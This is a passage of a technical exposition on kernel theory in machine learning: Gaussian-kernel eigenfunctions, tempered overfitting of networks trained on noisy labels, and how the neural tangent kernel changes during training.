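A single normally distributed input x shows where this comes from. If the kernel is much wider than the data, the series consists of a constant, a much smaller term in x, a still smaller term in x², and so on. The first eigenfunction is therefore nearly constant, and the second is nearly proportional to x. The third must be orthogonal to the constant, so it is proportional to u² − 1 instead of u², and continuing in this way gives the Hermite polynomials. Karkada and colleagues prove that the formula becomes exact for Gaussian data with any covariance in the limits of very wide Gaussian kernels and of power series whose coefficients c_ℓ fall very quickly.

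For the Gaussian kernel, c_ℓ is proportional to (2/w²)^ℓ, so each factor of uᵢ multiplies the eigenvalue by qᵢ = 2γᵢ/w². If q is 0.2 for the first direction and 0.002 for the fiftieth, a cubic function of the first coordinate has an eigenvalue proportional to 0.008, four times that of a linear function of the fiftieth. The kernel therefore learns this cubic function before that linear one, whereas on a uniform sphere it learns all linear functions before any cubic one.

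This formula may also explain why the Gaussian kernel overfits real data so mildly. If the variances fall as a power law, i^(−a), over many directions, so do the eigenvalues of the linear functions. Products of several coordinates add more eigenvalues, which can only slow the decay. With infinitely many directions, the Gaussian kernel would therefore have roughly a power-law spectrum and an overfitting coefficient of at most about a. Real inputs have finitely many coordinates, so the eigenvalues must eventually fall near-exponentially, but with hundreds of directions and all their products, it can take a very large sample to reach that point.

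Karkada and colleagues also need the target's coefficients to predict learning curves. They evaluate the Hermite polynomials on sample images, remove the overlaps that arise because real data aren't exactly Gaussian, and project the labels onto the result. They then put the eigenvalues and coefficients into the same test-error formula that gives the overfitting coefficient. They do all this without building or diagonalising a kernel matrix.

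The predicted curves closely match the measured ones for up to about 10,000 training images. The tests used SVHN, a reduced version of ImageNet, and CIFAR-5m, which has over five million artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. Some targets were single polynomials, and others came from real labels, such as those separating vehicles from animals or even digits from odd ones. For the Laplace kernel on ImageNet, the theory also predicts how many training images it takes to reduce the squared error on a polynomial to 0.5.

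This success supports both the assumption that the inputs are roughly Gaussian and the assumption that the eigenfunctions act like independent Gaussian variables in the test-error formula. The second does not follow from the first, because u² − 1 is far from normally distributed even when u is normal.

The formula works less well in three situations:

- The kernel is too narrow, so that later terms of the power series are not much smaller than earlier ones.
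- The data have few effective dimensions. Karkada and colleagues measure these by (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², which is only about 9 for unprocessed CIFAR images. The Laplace kernel needs about 20, so for SVHN they first partly equalised the variances and rescaled every image to the same length.
- The data are far from Gaussian. Agreement gets worse from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST, and worse again on a table of mushroom characteristics.

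The formula is also limited for kernels with a kink, such as the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK. Their coefficients c_ℓ eventually grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues increase without limit, so Karkada and colleagues have to cut the series off, usually at a degree between 5 and 10. The formula therefore describes the leading eigenvalues but omits the power-law tail, which determines the damage from noise at very large n.

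Geifman and colleagues numerically computed the later eigenvalues on Abalone, a small UCI dataset of shellfish measurements. The NTK and Laplace kernel spectra decayed at similar rates, as they do on the sphere.

### Networks trained on noisy labels

Mallinar and colleagues tested whether neural networks also overfit in a tempered way. They replaced a chosen fraction of the training labels with wrong ones, trained networks without weight decay or other regularisation until the networks fitted every label, and measured the error on clean test labels. They repeated this with larger and larger training sets to see what value the error was approaching.

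| Network | Task | Wrong labels | Result when interpolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet (convolutional) | CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | 0 to 50% | Tempered |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0 to 90% | Tempered |
| Wide ResNet | SVHN, digit 0 or 1 | 0 to 50% | Tempered |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 1,024 units | Constant label on a sphere in 10 dimensions | 0 to 50% | Tempered |

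In every case the test error approached a value above zero and below chance. The last task is the most striking because the correct answer is the same for every input. The network did not learn this constant when some labels were wrong, even with up to 360,000 training points. A VGG network, which lacks the shortcut connections of a ResNet, gave a similar result on a larger image set, but Mallinar and colleagues could do only one run.

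With early stopping, however, the test error on the SVHN task fell towards zero as the training set grew, even with many wrong labels. The stopping epoch was chosen by cross-validation at each noise level and sample size. Test error also fell towards zero for fully connected networks trained for a single epoch to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. Kernel theory predicts this, since stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as adding a ridge penalty.

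A regression experiment shows the transition within a single run. The inputs lay on a sphere in five dimensions, and each label was 1 plus normal noise of variance 1, so the best possible test error was 1. The network's test error came close to this early in training. Once the training error fell below 1, the network had to be fitting noise, and its test error rose from then on, settling at a finite level that depended little on the number of training points.

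The networks were tempered, as the theory of their kernels would suggest, but the theory did not predict how much label noise would raise their test error. In these classification experiments, test error as a function of the fraction of wrong labels approached a line with a slope of about one, so 10% wrong labels added roughly 10 points of error, as happens with nearest-neighbour prediction. The Laplace kernel on MNIST was far less sensitive, and in regression the formula predicts an excess error of only σ²/m for wide ReLU networks. Mallinar and colleagues regard the slope of one as unexplained. All the data sets were of moderate size, so the limits are extrapolations.

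### How the tangent kernel moves during training

NTK theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel changes as the weights change. Its eigenvalues may change, its eigenvectors may turn towards the target, or both.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measure the turning by the alignment

yᵀKₙy / (|y|² ‖Kₙ‖)

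where ‖Kₙ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Kₙ. The alignment reaches its maximum of 1 when Kₙ is proportional to yyᵀ, so that the kernel has a single eigenvector and it points along the labels. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Alignment rose during training, and it rose more with larger step sizes, even when they compared networks with the same training loss.

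Most of the increase in alignment came in short bursts. With a fixed step size η, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, which closely tracks that of the kernel, tends to climb to about 2/η, the limit of stable training, and then oscillate around it. The alignment grew fastest while this eigenvalue was falling. In the fully connected network, it rose by 0.029 during one such phase of six steps, then fell by 0.021 over the next 15 steps as the eigenvalue rose again. After rescaling, the squared norm of the interpolant under the current kernel, yᵀKₙ⁻¹y, also dropped suddenly in these phases, so as the kernel changed, a function of smaller norm could fit the labels. In a simpler linear network, the relative sizes of the eigenvalues barely changed while the eigenvectors turned.

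Some patterns persist despite these changes. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a convolutional and a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and compared the labels with the kernel's eigenvectors at several points in training. At each point, the squared component of the labels along each eigenvector, except the first few, was roughly proportional to the square of the corresponding eigenvalue. They computed this on batches of 100 images, so the result doesn't cover eigenvalues much further down the list.

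They explain the square by considering two inputs separated by a small angle θ. If similar inputs have similar labels, the two labels differ by order θ, and their squared component along the eigenvector (1, −1) is of order θ². The ReLU kernel has a kink, so the matching eigenvalue is of order θ, and the squared component therefore scales as the square of the eigenvalue. For a smooth kernel the eigenvalue would be of order θ², so the squared component would scale in proportion to the eigenvalue itself. Random label errors break the pattern because they have components of similar size along every eigenvector.

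In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2-style language models on short stories, and other models to predict the next pixel of an image. At each stage of training, they estimated which eigenvalues of the current kernel were driving the loss down. Learning moved from the large eigenvalues to the small ones, as fixed-kernel theory predicts, and larger models got further into the tail. But this progress depended partly on the kernel changing during training. The networks' gradients grew as learning reached smaller eigenvalues, which kept the loss falling, whereas models with frozen internal features stalled.

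Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on one Hermite polynomial at a time, in a regime where the features adapt. Polynomials with larger kernel eigenvalues took less time to learn, as the kernel theory predicts. But the training time grew as one over the square root of the eigenvalue, rather than as one over the eigenvalue, as it would with a fixed kernel. A polynomial whose eigenvalue was 10,000 times smaller took about 100 times as long.

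How much the kernel changes depends on where training starts. *How Learnable Grids Recover Fine Detail in Low Dimensions* (2025) studies networks that learn a signal from its coordinates, and reports that the kernel's spectrum was very different at the end of training than at the start, though fairly constant over the second half. The kernel can change much less when a pretrained model is fine-tuned. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), the kernel of the language model LLaMA 3-8B settled after the first epoch of fine-tuning on a set of science questions. Over the next three epochs, its alignment with the pretrained kernel changed by only 0.0015 on average.

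Replacing the initial kernel with the final one would not fix the theory of overfitting, because the test-error formula assumes that the kernel does not depend on the label noise. When training aligns the kernel with the training labels, it also aligns it with their errors. This could make the noise easier to fit and more harmful, or it could strengthen the signal enough to outweigh that harm. One could test this by corrupting a known fraction of the labels, training to interpolation, and tracking the kernel's alignment with the true labels and with the errors separately.
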